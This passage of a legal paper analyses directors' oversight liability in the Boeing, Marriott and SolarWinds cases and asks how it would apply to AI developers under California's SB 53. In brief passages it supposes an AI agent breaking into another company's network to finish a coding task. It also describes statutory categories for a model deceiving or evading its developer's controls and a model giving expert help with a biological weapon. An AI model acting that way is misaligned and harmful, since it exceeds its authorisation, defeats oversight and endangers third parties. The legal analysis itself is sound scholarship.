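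The stockholders also had to show that the directors knew they were falling short. Zurn inferred this from the missing structures, as Strine had, but she also relied on the directors' own words. Five days after the second crash, director Arthur Collins proposed that the board devote a whole meeting to quality. He reminded fellow director David Calhoun that at Medtronic, where both had been on the board, every meeting had begun with product quality and safety. Calhoun later told newspapers that Boeing's board had met "very, very quickly" after the Lion Air crash and had considered grounding the plane, but the complaint alleged that both claims were false.

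Collins wrote his email after both crashes, so it is weak evidence of what the board knew before the first one. His recollection of Medtronic is more damaging, because it suggests two of the directors already knew what a board does when it takes product safety seriously.

### What Boeing's board did between the crashes

Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, first wrote to the board about the Lion Air crash a week after it happened. On November 12 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had not told airlines or pilots about MCAS. Muilenburg told the directors that the article was false, that the plane was safe and that the flight crew was to blame. He invited them to an optional call on November 23, for which there are no minutes. By then the FAA had estimated that without a fix the existing fleet would have one fatal crash every two to three years. Boeing's own analysis supported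 this estimate, but management did not brief the board on the risk.

The board's first regular meeting after the crash was in mid-December and lasted two days. The board allotted five minutes to a list of eight items, one of which was delays to 737 MAX deliveries, and another five to a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. In February 2019 the directors formally decided to "delay any investigation" until the regulators had finished theirs or the board thought one appropriate. The Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed two weeks later.

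Zurn held that this supported a red-flag claim. Such a claim normally assumes a working reporting system, but she had found that Boeing had none, and she did not resolve this difficulty. Even if Boeing had the systems its lawyers described, the directors had ignored the crash, which the press had covered so widely that they didn't need an internal system to learn about it. Directors are usually not liable when they respond to a warning and the response fails, but these directors had accepted management's assurances and put off finding out more.

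She wrote that the board "was aware or should have been aware" that its response fell short. "Should have been aware" is the language of negligence, which is looser than the earlier cases allow. Under *Stone v. Ritter*, directors must actually have known that their response fell short. The facts may well support actual knowledge, but a judge deciding the case after a trial would have had to apply the stricter standard.

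Zurn dismissed the other claims. The board had let Muilenburg retire with about $38.6 million in unvested share awards, but avoiding a public fight with him was a legitimate business reason for doing so. The stockholders had also given no good reason why the board couldn't decide for itself whether to sue the officers.

### The $237.5 million settlement

The parties settled in November 2021 for $237.5 million, payable to Boeing. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, lists the reforms that came with it:

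- an independent Aerospace Safety Committee of the board, which had first set up a committee of that name in August 2019
- a safety organisation inside the company that reports to this committee and to the chief engineer
- extensive safety reporting to the committee and the full board
- at least three directors with knowledge of aviation, engineering or product safety
- different people as chief executive and chair of the board

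The stockholders' lawyer, Joel Friedlander, explained the settlement amount at the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court* (2022). He thought the stockholders' stronger claim was that the directors should have acted in the months between the Lion Air crash and the second crash. To win on the earlier period, the stockholders would have had to prove that better oversight would have caught the defect before Boeing built and sold the planes. The stronger claim covered far less than the full $20 billion, though, because Boeing would have had to ground and repair the fleet even if the directors had acted immediately after the Lion Air crash.

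Insurance imposed another limit. The directors' policies covered $550 million, of which Boeing could draw on $280 million. The $550 million was more than the most likely defendants could have paid themselves, and Friedlander said the insurers' money would not have been available if the stockholders had insisted that the directors contribute personally. The settlement was about 43% of the coverage and a little over 1% of the $20 billion.

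### The door-plug accident and the new board

On January 5, 2024, a panel blew off the side of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX at about 15,000 feet after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, fills a space in the fuselage where some airlines have an emergency exit. Seven passengers and a crew member had minor injuries, and the plane landed safely. Investigators found that four bolts were missing. The fuselage had come from a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, with defective rivets. Boeing workers removed the bolts to reach the rivets and never put them back. Nobody on the job that day had experience with door plugs. The workers did not record the removal and closed the plug without a quality inspection.

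The FAA grounded 171 aircraft, capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month, and identified 97 alleged failures to comply with regulations in an audit. The Department of Justice concluded that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement under which it had avoided prosecution over the crashes.

Three public pension funds then sued 25 current and former directors and officers, five of whom had also been defendants in the first case. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon note in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* that Zurn, by then a justice, returned to the Court of Chancery to hear the new case.

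The funds could hardly argue that this board had no reporting system. The board met at least every two months, and at every meeting it discussed aircraft safety and heard from managers about safety and quality risks in the commercial aircraft business. The chief aerospace safety officer gave a separate update twice a year. The Aerospace Safety Committee, made up of independent directors with relevant expertise, met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. It reviewed recent incidents and their causes, and Boeing aimed to tell directors about significant incidents within 24 hours. The audit committee received an annual report on compliance risks, which covered matters such as manufacturing records.

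The directors also reacted quickly to the accident. The safety committee met within a day and twice more the following week, and the factory was inspected on January 18. After the Lion Air crash, by contrast, the board did not hold its first call for more than three weeks.

### When a warning counts as a red flag

The funds relied mainly on a red-flag claim. They used 95 pages of their complaint to describe reports that the board and its committees had received over three years, and argued that nearly every problem in them was a red flag. Zurn quoted with approval a line from Boeing's lawyers, "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". She thought the funds' approach would punish directors for doing what the law requires. A board that demands detailed safety reports will receive a lot of bad news, and directors would be safer knowing less if every item could later be used to prove disloyalty.

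She required a warning that the company was breaking the law or otherwise heading for serious harm. The directors had to have seen the warning, and the need to act on it had to be so clear that ignoring it would imply a conscious disregard of duty. The warning also had to concern misconduct similar to whatever caused the harm. None of the reports met all of these conditions.

Many of them described business risk. The directors knew that Boeing had an inexperienced workforce after the pandemic, that parts from Spirit often needed repair and that delays forced workers to do some jobs out of sequence. Zurn regarded these as general risks of building complicated machines, which a board has to weigh against cost and speed. Quoting an earlier decision, she wrote, "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white." A judge can't easily decide how many experienced mechanics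 would have been enough, but she can decide whether the company kept a record the law required.

Under this approach, the reports about staffing and suppliers counted for little because they concerned business risk. Yet they were among the most relevant warnings the board received, since inexperienced workers repairing a defective Spirit fuselage caused the accident.

The failure to record the removal of the bolts did involve a legal duty, because the FAA requires such records. Directors learned from the compliance reports for 2022 and 2023 that Boeing had received letters of investigation and other formal notices from the FAA. But the funds did not plead that the directors knew the subject of those notices, so Zurn would not infer that they had seen a warning about removal records. Failing to ask what a formal investigation concerns may be careless, but it doesn't prove that a director knew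 he was neglecting his job.

The evidence on stamping was harder for the directors to explain away. Workers stamp a manufacturing step to certify that they have completed it, and some were stamping incorrectly. The board knew about this compliance problem and knew that it had remained steady from 2021 to 2023 because the company's efforts had not yet made much difference. The distinction between business and legal risk did not help the directors here, so Zurn relied instead on what managers had told them about the response, which included a search for root causes, mandatory training and simpler instructions. Because managers were working on the problem, she saw nothing that required the board to step in.

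Even a known and continuing breach of legal requirements is therefore not always a red flag. Directors may leave it to managers who appear to be dealing with it in good faith. Zurn did not say how many years of unsuccessful effort would be too many.

Other reports, which had no clear connection to the accident, covered debris left inside aircraft, unapproved parts, poor control of tools and alleged retaliation against employees who worked on certification. The funds did not plead that any of these had contributed to the blowout, and a report of mistakes at a factory is not a warning of every accident that might follow.

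The funds also argued that the directors had approved production targets that Boeing could not meet safely or legally. Deliberately breaking the law for profit is bad faith, but the funds did not allege that the targets broke any law. According to their own complaint, Boeing delayed production increases when defects or regulators' orders required it. Zurn dismissed the whole suit.

### Comparing the three boards

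| | Blue Bell before the outbreak | Boeing before and between the crashes | Boeing before the door-plug accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee for product safety | None | None | Aerospace Safety Committee |
| Safety at board meetings | No sign of regular discussion | Not a regular topic | A topic at every meeting |
| How directors learned of problems | Managers chose what to tell them | Managers chose what to tell them | Regular reports and prompt notice of serious incidents |
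| Response to warnings | Warnings never reached the board | Put off an investigation after the first crash | Monitored management's efforts to fix problems |
| Harm | 3 deaths and a total recall | 346 deaths and a grounding of twenty months | 8 minor injuries and a cap on production |
| Ruling on the oversight claim | Reporting-system claim could proceed | Both kinds of claim could proceed | Dismissed |

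Deaths alone don't explain which claims survived, although the last two rows could give that impression. The Clovis claim survived even though the loss was a fall in the company's value. Zurn's reasons for dismissing the second Boeing suit would apply equally if the Alaska Airlines plane had crashed, because the directors would have received the same reports and made the same efforts beforehand. The size of the disaster may still have had some influence. In 2021 Zurn wrote that she could appreciate the breadth of the stockholders' theory partly because of the scale of the tragedy.

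Directors must try in good faith to monitor the company's central risks, so a bad outcome does not decide whether they are liable. Boeing's directors did not have to prevent the door-plug accident. In the first Boeing case, the directors had not really tried to monitor aircraft safety before the first crash, and they had chosen not to investigate an obvious warning after it.

The rulings that let claims proceed did not find any director liable. In *Marchand* and the first Boeing case, the judges assumed that the stockholders' factual allegations were true and drew reasonable inferences in their favour. The directors had not yet given their side at a trial, and the Boeing directors settled before one took place. *A Director's Mission* (Diffley, Schiltz and Lange, 2019) makes the same point about *Clovis*.

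Company records matter a great deal at this stage. In the first Boeing case, the company handed over more than 630,000 pages before the stockholders sued. Zurn held that she could infer that evidence favourable to the directors did not exist if it was missing from those pages. A board that discussed safety but kept no record of it could therefore look the same as one that never discussed it. In the second case, the stockholders again obtained company records, but these showed years of meetings, reports and plans to fix problems, and the directors used them to win.

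Oversight liability gives directors a good reason to stay informed, but a company with an informed board can still make a dangerous product. Boeing had the committee and the reporting that the first settlement required, yet investigators described the production mishaps behind the door-plug accident as symptoms of "systemic nonconformance issues". An AI developer's directors could similarly hear at every meeting that the safeguards on their models were not improving, ask what managers were doing about it and accept a plausible answer. Under Zurn's reasoning they would probably not be liable, even if the safeguards later failed.

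## Can a safety risk count if no law governs it?

Blue Bell, Clovis and Boeing all worked under detailed safety regulation. Judges inferred that their directors had knowingly neglected a duty, but the rulings don't show whether the danger of the product or the rules that governed it mattered more to that inference. Lawsuits over data breaches help to separate the two, because a breach can badly damage a company and its customers even if the company's own security broke no law. Delaware judges dismissed two important suits of this kind, against the directors of Marriott and SolarWinds.

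### What Marriott's directors knew

Marriott bought Starwood, another hotel company, for $13 billion in September 2016. Hackers had been inside Starwood's reservation database since 2014, and Marriott did not discover them until the autumn of 2018. By then the hackers had exposed the personal information of up to 500 million guests, including passport numbers and card details. A St. Louis firefighters' pension fund brought a derivative suit against Marriott's directors.

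Marriott's board ranked cybersecurity as the company's biggest risk for 2016 and its second biggest for 2017. In February 2017 the chief information officer told the directors about several security gaps at Starwood, which had not required its hotels to encrypt card data from end to end or to follow the payment card industry's security standard. That same week, the audit committee learned that internal auditors had rated Marriott's cybersecurity "Needs Improvement". Managers promised to start fixing the problems immediately, and the consultancy PwC made recommendations. The full board received its next update a year later.

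Will (2021), in *Firemen’s Retirement System of St. Louis v. Sorenson*, dismissed the suit. The directors had received regular reports and hired outside experts, so the fund could not show that the board lacked a reporting system. The fund also argued, as a red flag, that the directors had learned in February 2017 that Starwood's systems were breaking the law. Will disagreed because the payment card standard is not law. A body founded by Visa, Mastercard and other card companies sets it, and financial institutions contractually require merchants to follow it. Directors can therefore know that their company falls short of an industry standard without knowing that it is breaking any law.

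Some binding laws did apply to Marriott. In October 2020 the UK's data-protection regulator fined the company £18.4 million over the breach. A US federal court also let guests pursue claims that Marriott had taken too long to notify them. But the fund's complaint contained no specific facts suggesting that the directors had knowingly allowed a violation. The directors heard about the malware on September 18, 2018, but Marriott did not learn that the hackers might have reached customers' personal information until November 19. It told the public eleven days later.

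A red-flag claim therefore requires proof both that the company broke the law and that the directors knew about the violation. Blue Bell's directors didn't know about the listeria either, but the claim against them was that they had made no effort to find out, which was not true of Marriott's board.

Will accepted that the repairs had probably been too slow and wrote that cybersecurity had become "a central compliance risk" that boards across many industries should monitor. But she thought the fund had described "a flawed effort", not a deliberate failure to act. She also stressed that a hacker had caused the harm, so Marriott was the victim of the crime and not its perpetrator.

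### Why SolarWinds' directors won

SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. Its main product, Orion, needs access to the customer's systems to work. According to the stockholders' complaint, Russian hackers broke into the system on which SolarWinds built Orion as early as January 2019 and hid malicious code in its updates. The updates gave the hackers access to the systems of customers who installed them. The attack affected up to 18,000 customers, including the Pentagon. SolarWinds discovered it in December 2020, and its shares lost almost 40% of their value.

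The board had done much less than Marriott's. Two committees were responsible for cybersecurity. One received a briefing in February 2019, added the subject to its charter two months later and planned another discussion for January 2020 that never took place. The complaint alleged that the other never discussed cybersecurity, although the company later produced minutes of a discussion in April 2020. The full board did not discuss cybersecurity in the 26 months between the company's stock-market listing and the discovery of the attack. Meanwhile, the company was using the password "solarwinds123". An outsider warned the IT team about it in November 2019, but the complaint did not allege that anyone told the directors.

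In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), Glasscock, the judge who had earlier dismissed the Goldman Sachs suit, called cybersecurity mission critical for online service providers because their business depends on customers sharing access to their information. He also pointed to disclosure rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and to guidelines from a stock exchange. A risk can evidently be mission critical even when no regulator sets safety rules for it, as regulators do for ice cream and aircraft.

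Glasscock still dismissed the claim because the stockholders had not credibly alleged that SolarWinds itself broke the law, the board had "at least a minimal reporting system", and the directors had not ignored warnings clear enough to suggest bad faith. He therefore did not have to decide how far a court may review directors' oversight of a mission-critical risk when the company has broken no law.

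The system was minimal. Glasscock counted the one briefing as oversight, and he held that committees exercise business judgment when they decide what to pass on to the full board. He thought 26 months without a report should have concerned a prudent director. But he regarded the failure to ask for one as a breach of the duty of care, and SolarWinds' charter exempted its directors from damages for that. If an AI developer's safety committee heard one briefing about dangerous biology in two years and never mentioned it to the board, the directors could defend themselves in much the same way.

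Glasscock also read *Marchand* in a way that helps directors when no statute governs a risk. Strine had inferred bad faith from the lack of any board-level effort to monitor food safety. According to Glasscock, the lack of a system for a particular risk does not by itself show bad faith, and he thought this especially important for risks "outside the realm of positive law". His reading makes sense if the issue is what the directors knew. A director of a food company can hardly be unaware that food-safety law exists. If a company's main danger is unregulated, a director can more plausibly say she thought management was responsible for it.

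In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2023), three Delaware Supreme Court justices affirmed the dismissal in a short order. They adopted Glasscock's reasons without adding their own, so they did not resolve the questions he had left open.

### Must the company have broken the law?

In the SolarWinds case, the Delaware Court of Chancery came close to saying that an oversight claim requires a violation of law. Vice Chancellor Glasscock observed that viable oversight claims had historically involved a company's violation of positive law, and he read Vice Chancellor Will's decision as suggesting that a violation is "still likely a necessary underpinning" of a successful claim. In August 2026, Vice Chancellor Zurn still relied on the distinction between business and legal risks when she dismissed the second Boeing suit.

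But neither cybersecurity decision made illegality a formal requirement. Both judges could dismiss because the stockholders had not shown bad faith. Glasscock wrote that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for a failure to monitor business risk, yet he could imagine "an extreme hypothetical" in which directors' bad faith would lead to it. He did not describe one, but a plausible example is a board that knows its product might kill thousands of people and deliberately arranges not to be told about the danger.

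The Disney decision's definition of bad faith allows for such a case, because directors can know they have a duty to stay informed about their company even if its products are lawful. But stockholders would have difficulty proving what the directors knew. A safety statute helps them because directors who know what the company must do are less likely to have neglected it innocently.

Stockholders would need a statute less if they had direct evidence of the state of mind of an AI developer's directors, such as an email in which they agreed that they ought to see the safety tests but preferred not to know the results.

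### Does it matter who does the harm?

Stockholders must also show a sufficient connection between the harm to the company and what the board did or failed to do. In SolarWinds, Glasscock was not sure that this connection exists when outside criminals attack the company. Blue Bell's food safety, by contrast, was at least in theory within the company's control. Glasscock noted that courts had discussed the subject almost entirely in cases where the company itself acted illegally.

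If hackers stole a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and used the copy to do damage, the AI developer would be the victim of a crime, as Marriott and SolarWinds were. Without a law on how to protect the weights, a court would probably treat how much to spend on security as a business decision.

The connection is stronger in the earlier pathogen example. A criminal still comes between the board and the deaths, as the directors would certainly point out. But he used the company's product in the way the testers had said an amateur could, rather than breaking into the company. The SolarWinds complaint did not explain what the committees should have told the board or how that would have prevented the attack. Here the stockholders could say that the directors should have heard about the test result and delayed the release until the model had better safeguards.

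A model might also cause harm that nobody intended. Suppose a customer asks an AI agent, a model that can operate a computer, to fix some software, and the agent breaks into another company's network to get what it needs. This resembles the Boeing crashes, in which the aircraft's own software forced the nose down. The developer can't call itself the victim, because no outside criminal was involved.

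Even then, the stockholders would have dealt with only one of Glasscock's doubts. They could connect the harm to the company's product, but they would still have to explain why the directors' neglect was bad faith if the company had broken no law.

### Can voluntary standards supply the missing duty?

Fields with few laws often have plenty of guidance. The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. If a board ignored it, stockholders might argue that the board had neglected a recognised duty.

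The cybersecurity cases weaken this argument. The payment card standard in the Marriott case was less voluntary than NIST's framework, because merchants had to follow it by contract, but Will still held that failing to comply with it did not violate positive law. She cited an earlier Delaware decision that reached the same conclusion about "nonbinding recommendations".

The SolarWinds stockholders relied on guidance from the SEC, which enforces securities law. The guidance said that companies "are required" to maintain controls over their disclosures, including those about cybersecurity. Glasscock concluded that this concerned what a company tells investors and did not establish any law about how it must protect its computers. He also gave no legal force to a cybersecurity guide from the New York Stock Exchange, where SolarWinds' shares traded, because the stockholders had not alleged that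 it was binding.

Guidance can still help stockholders in other ways. Glasscock mentioned the exchange's guidelines in explaining why cybersecurity was mission critical, so NIST's framework might help show that a danger is central to an AI developer's business. The framework might also help prove what the directors knew. If testers told the board that a result fell far below a standard the company claimed to follow, the directors could not easily say they had missed the result's significance. A legislature can also make a standard binding by writing it into a statute.

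### Should the duty go further?

Scholars have debated whether oversight liability should extend to lawful dangers. Hill and Zakiani (2024), in *What Should Caremark Encompass?*, argue that it should cover some business risks and some ethical violations, and that established Delaware principles already support this. In a post of the same name on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Hill notes that the most successful claims involved "salient and visceral harms to third parties", such as the Boeing crashes. She suggests that the duty is meant to make boards watch for harm to outsiders that would also seriously damage the company. On this view, it shouldn't matter whether the harm involves breaking a law.

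This would cover the pathogen example. Hill also says the law has difficulty keeping up with technologies that can cause real harm, which is a good reason not to wait for a statute on every new danger.

Her theory is harder to assess as an account of what Delaware judges have done. The Blue Bell and Boeing cases involved both deaths and regulation, so they fit her explanation and the traditional one equally well. The Clovis claim survived without visible harm to outsiders, which suggests that regulation matters on its own. The claims over cyberattacks failed even though the attacks affected huge numbers of outsiders, but nobody died and both boards had some kind of reporting system. None of these cases involved a board that made no effort to monitor a deadly but unregulated danger.

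Hill considers the objections that a broader duty would discourage useful risks, draw judges into business decisions and put capable people off becoming directors. She replies that the duty concerns only the board's process, so directors who follow a good process are safe from liability. She adds that companies already have to deal with many rules and norms beyond the law. The American Law Institute, an influential body of judges, lawyers and scholars, defines compliance risk to include the consequences of failing to follow a company's own code of ethics or a binding industry code. An AI developer's published safety policy might fit this definition more easily than NIST's framework. But the Institute's definition is not positive law either, and Will's reasoning leaves little room for it.

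Hill's last reply is that judges can influence boards without awarding damages. Delaware judges often describe how good directors behave even when they dismiss the claim, as they did in both cybersecurity opinions, and lawyers pass the advice on to their clients. This is an easy way to improve oversight, but it would do little about directors willing to ignore the advice.

Shapira is mainly concerned with how courts infer bad faith. When stockholders allege that directors approved a plan to profit from breaking the rules, judges look at how clear the legal duty was and how widespread the violations were. A developer with no AI statute to obey gives them little to work with there, so its stockholders would have to rely on how central the danger was to the business. Shapira says a risk can be mission critical for any of three reasons:

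- It is obviously central to the business, like food safety for an ice-cream maker.
- The company itself has described it as central, for example in its mission statement.
- It could ruin the company's reputation.

AI developers that publicly warn of a catastrophe would have trouble denying that the risk is central. Awkwardly, a developer that never mentioned the danger would give stockholders less evidence. The reputation test would often cover lawful risks, but Shapira limits it to rare disasters and acknowledges that courts are reluctant to treat nonlegal risks as mission critical.

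He reads the cybersecurity cases more broadly than the opinions justify. He thinks directors of companies that sell online must ensure that the board or a committee receives periodic briefings on cybersecurity. But Glasscock only assumed, "without finding", that directors had a known duty to act on cybersecurity, and held that the SolarWinds directors would win anyway.

Bainbridge (2021) opposes a wider duty in *Don't Compound the Caremark Mistake by Extending it to ESG Oversight*. He writes about environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters on which companies have no legal obligation. He concedes that Allen's original *Caremark* opinion mentioned "business performance" as well as legal compliance, so he objects to an extension mostly on policy grounds. In a post of the same name on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he argues that the decision was itself a mistake, which Allen could make because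 nobody was going to appeal a settlement. He thinks later courts made it worse by moving oversight from the duty of care to the duty of loyalty. He also argues that even a small risk of liability may make directors too cautious.

Bainbridge also thinks that advocates want to use corporate law to impose policies that they couldn't get through the legislature. By that reasoning, elected lawmakers should decide which safety tests an AI developer must run, and judges should not use stockholder suits to impose requirements that lawmakers haven't. He predicts that, under a wider duty, directors could reliably protect themselves only by following whatever experts called best practice. NIST's framework could then become compulsory in effect, even though lawmakers had never voted to require it.

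This objection is serious if a judge would hold directors liable for not running a particular test. It is weaker against a duty only to find out what the company's own tests show, because that duty would not dictate how to build the model or when to release it. Bainbridge also worries about social goals unrelated to profit, but directors who care only about the stockholders' money should still want to know about a danger that could bankrupt the company.

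Ebrahim (2025) argues in *Against Corporate Oversight* that fear of liability has made directors too cautious about cybersecurity risks without giving companies effective protection, and that judges review directors' conduct with the benefit of hindsight. He would rely instead on the business judgment rule, which he thinks better balances taking technological risks with keeping the company safe. His proposals include moving oversight back under the duty of care and shifting it towards officers.

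The examples that open his article are cases against companies and executives under other laws, so they don't show that oversight suits frighten directors. Uber's former security chief was convicted after a data breach, the Federal Trade Commission took action against the drinks seller Drizly and its chief executive, and the SEC charged SolarWinds and its information-security chief. The directors of Marriott and SolarWinds won their oversight cases before trial. Some directors may still be more afraid than they need to be, but a little extra caution could be worthwhile where outsiders would bear most of the losses from a catastrophe.

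Suppose that a developer has no AI-specific statute to follow. One board never asks whether the company's model could help someone make a pathogen. Another reads the testers' report, discusses the danger in good faith and approves the release. The positions lead to roughly these results:

| | The board never asked | The board studied the danger and approved the release |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware Court of Chancery in the SolarWinds case | Unsettled, and very difficult for stockholders | Protected |
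| Hill and Zakiani | A claim should be possible | Protected by a good process |
| Shapira | A claim is possible if the danger is central to the business | Probably protected |
| Bainbridge | No claim, because no law required the board to ask | Protected |
| Ebrahim | Probably no damages, because the failure would be a breach of care | Protected |

Scholars disagree about liability for boards that never ask about a safety risk no law governs. Even Hill and Zakiani's proposal would not make a board liable for choosing to accept a terrible risk. It might not make many careless boards liable either, unless judges also expected more of directors than they did in SolarWinds, where one briefing in 26 months helped to show that the board had a reporting system.

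## Does California's SB 53 make catastrophic risk a compliance matter?

Stockholders of Marriott and SolarWinds lost their lawsuits partly because they could not show that their company had broken a law. Stockholders of a large AI developer may find this easier to show, because California now has a statute on catastrophic risk from frontier models. SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it, but lets them decide most of what the plan contains.

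The act was a political compromise. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Newsom signed SB 53 only after legislators had softened it to overcome industry resistance.

### Which developers and dangers the act covers

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later training counts towards the total, so a developer that takes a model trained with 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations and adds another 0.3 × 10²⁶ has a frontier model.

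A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model. It becomes a large frontier developer, with more duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up with no sales could count as large if a parent company with that much revenue controls it.

Catastrophic risk has a narrow meaning in the act. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of these things:

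- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

The earlier pathogen example appears to fit. The model gave expert-level help with a biological weapon, thousands of people died, and the testers' report made the danger foreseeable. The company might answer that the attacker could have learned the same things elsewhere, since the act excludes information that the public can get in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. That answer would be good if the model had only repeated a textbook, but it is less convincing if the model answered an amateur's questions and corrected his mistakes, which a textbook can't do.

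Some terrible outcomes fall outside the definition. If a chatbot gave fatal medical advice to 60 people in separate conversations, the deaths would not arise from a single incident and would probably not involve any of the listed kinds of conduct. A fall in share value doesn't count as property damage either, so a release that wiped out $100 billion of the developer's own value and hurt nobody else would not qualify, even though it would be a catastrophe for the stockholders.

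### What developers must do

| Duty | Who must comply | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it | Large frontier developers | Review at least once a year |
| Publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | No later than deployment |
| Send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
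| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | At all times |
| Protect safety staff who report dangers or violations | All frontier developers | At all times |

A large developer uses its frontier AI framework to explain how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies once a model reaches them, its use of outside evaluators and the security of unreleased model weights. It must also cover risks inside the company, such as a model getting around the controls meant to contain it.

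Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how much outsiders took part and any other steps they took under the framework.

Large developers send the summaries about internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, which also receives the incident reports. Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident: unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft of them, that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised; a loss of control that causes death or injury; and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. Deception counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk and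 occurs outside a test designed to elicit it. In the most urgent cases, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The ban on false statements exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. An honest but careless claim about a model's safety could therefore still violate the act. The exception covers only statements, so a developer has no equivalent defence if it misreads its own framework in good faith and releases a model in breach of it. This makes a violation by the company easier to prove than bad faith by its directors.

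The act's civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers. It depends on severity, with a maximum of $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The act has no rule for counting violations, and a single release might involve several, such as a breach of the framework and a misleading transparency report.

Stockholders may have trouble finding out about a violation. Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, though they must keep the full versions for five years. Reports to the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from California's public records law. Stockholders who suspect a violation would probably have to inspect the company's records, as Marchand did at Blue Bell.

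### How a published promise becomes a legal duty

Several large AI developers had safety frameworks before California required them, and the legislature described the practice in the act as voluntary. A developer that did not follow its framework might have embarrassed itself or faced a claim that it had misled customers, but no California statute on frontier models required it to comply.

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, and the penalty section lists a developer's failure to comply with its own framework as a violation. The bill's official digest omits the words "comply with". CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) and Plural's *SB 53* (2025) both reproduce the digest, so a reader who relied on either might think that the act required only a published plan. The words do appear in the enacted bill and in the codified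 section, as Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* shows.

Suppose a company's framework promises that, before each new model is released, outside experts will test whether it could help someone make biological weapons. If the company skips the test to release a model sooner, it violates SB 53, even if the model turns out to be harmless. If the directors knew about the promise and approved the release anyway, stockholders could argue that the directors intended to violate positive law, which the Disney decision treats as bad faith.

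The directors might reply that the promise is only company policy, as the payment card standard in the Marriott case was only an industry rule. This reply is weak because a statute requires AI developers to follow the frameworks they write.

The SEC guidance in the SolarWinds case is a better comparison for the directors, because Glasscock thought it concerned only disclosure to investors. Much of SB 53 also concerns disclosure, in this case to the public and the state. A judge could reasonably treat a late incident report as a disclosure failure that is weak evidence about the model's safety. But the duty to comply with the framework governs the company's conduct, so the comparison fails where the developer has promised a test or a safeguard in its framework.

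A voluntary standard can become binding in the same way. A developer must describe in its own framework how it approaches incorporating national and international standards. If it commits there to following NIST's framework for AI risks, it has to do so. A developer can avoid this by describing its approach in looser terms.

### Can a developer still release a dangerous model?

SB 53 sets no level of risk above which a developer is forbidden to release a model, and the state does not approve models before release. The framework must only explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. In the act's findings, the legislature described its aim as greater transparency and added that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care.

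In the pathogen example, suppose the company's framework promises only that senior managers will review all test results before a release. The managers read the testers' report, decide that the model's benefits are worth the danger and publish an accurate summary of the results. The company seems to have complied with SB 53, even though thousands of people later die. It would have to report the deaths to the state and might have broken other laws, but the decision to release the model would remain a business risk under the act.

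A developer can also change a promise that has become inconvenient, without permission or advance notice, and the new framework can be weaker. It must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The act sets no test for a good justification, so an honest statement that competitors are about to release similar models might be enough.

SB 53 allows a large developer to weaken or abandon a promise to pause development if it publishes and explains the change. This is a realistic possibility. KQED cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines.

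The act doesn't clearly say whether a company can release a model under a weakened framework before publishing the change, which it has 30 days to do. Suppose a company weakens its framework on Monday, releases a model on Tuesday that the old version would have blocked, and publishes the new version four weeks later. The company would say that it met the deadline. The Attorney General could answer that the act requires publication of the framework that applies to the company's models, and that for four weeks the public was reading one that no longer applied. He might also argue that leaving the old version online was misleading. A careful board would therefore have the company publish the change before the release.

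If the company releases the model in breach of its promise and weakens the promise a week later, the amendment does not excuse the violation of the act. The order of these two decisions could therefore determine whether directors approved a violation of law or made a lawful decision that the business judgment rule may protect.

### A precise promise and a vague one

How much the duty to comply restrains a board depends on the wording of the framework. Here are two invented clauses:

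- **Precise:** "We will not release a model if, with its help, more than 2 of 40 volunteers without biology training pass our pathogen test."
- **Vague:** "Before release, we will apply safeguards that we consider appropriate to the risks we have identified."

If the testers tell the board that 11 of the 40 volunteers passed and the directors approve the release, they have approved a violation of the precise clause. A director who had read the clause and the report could not plausibly claim to have misunderstood, because she only had to compare 11 with the clause's limit of 2.

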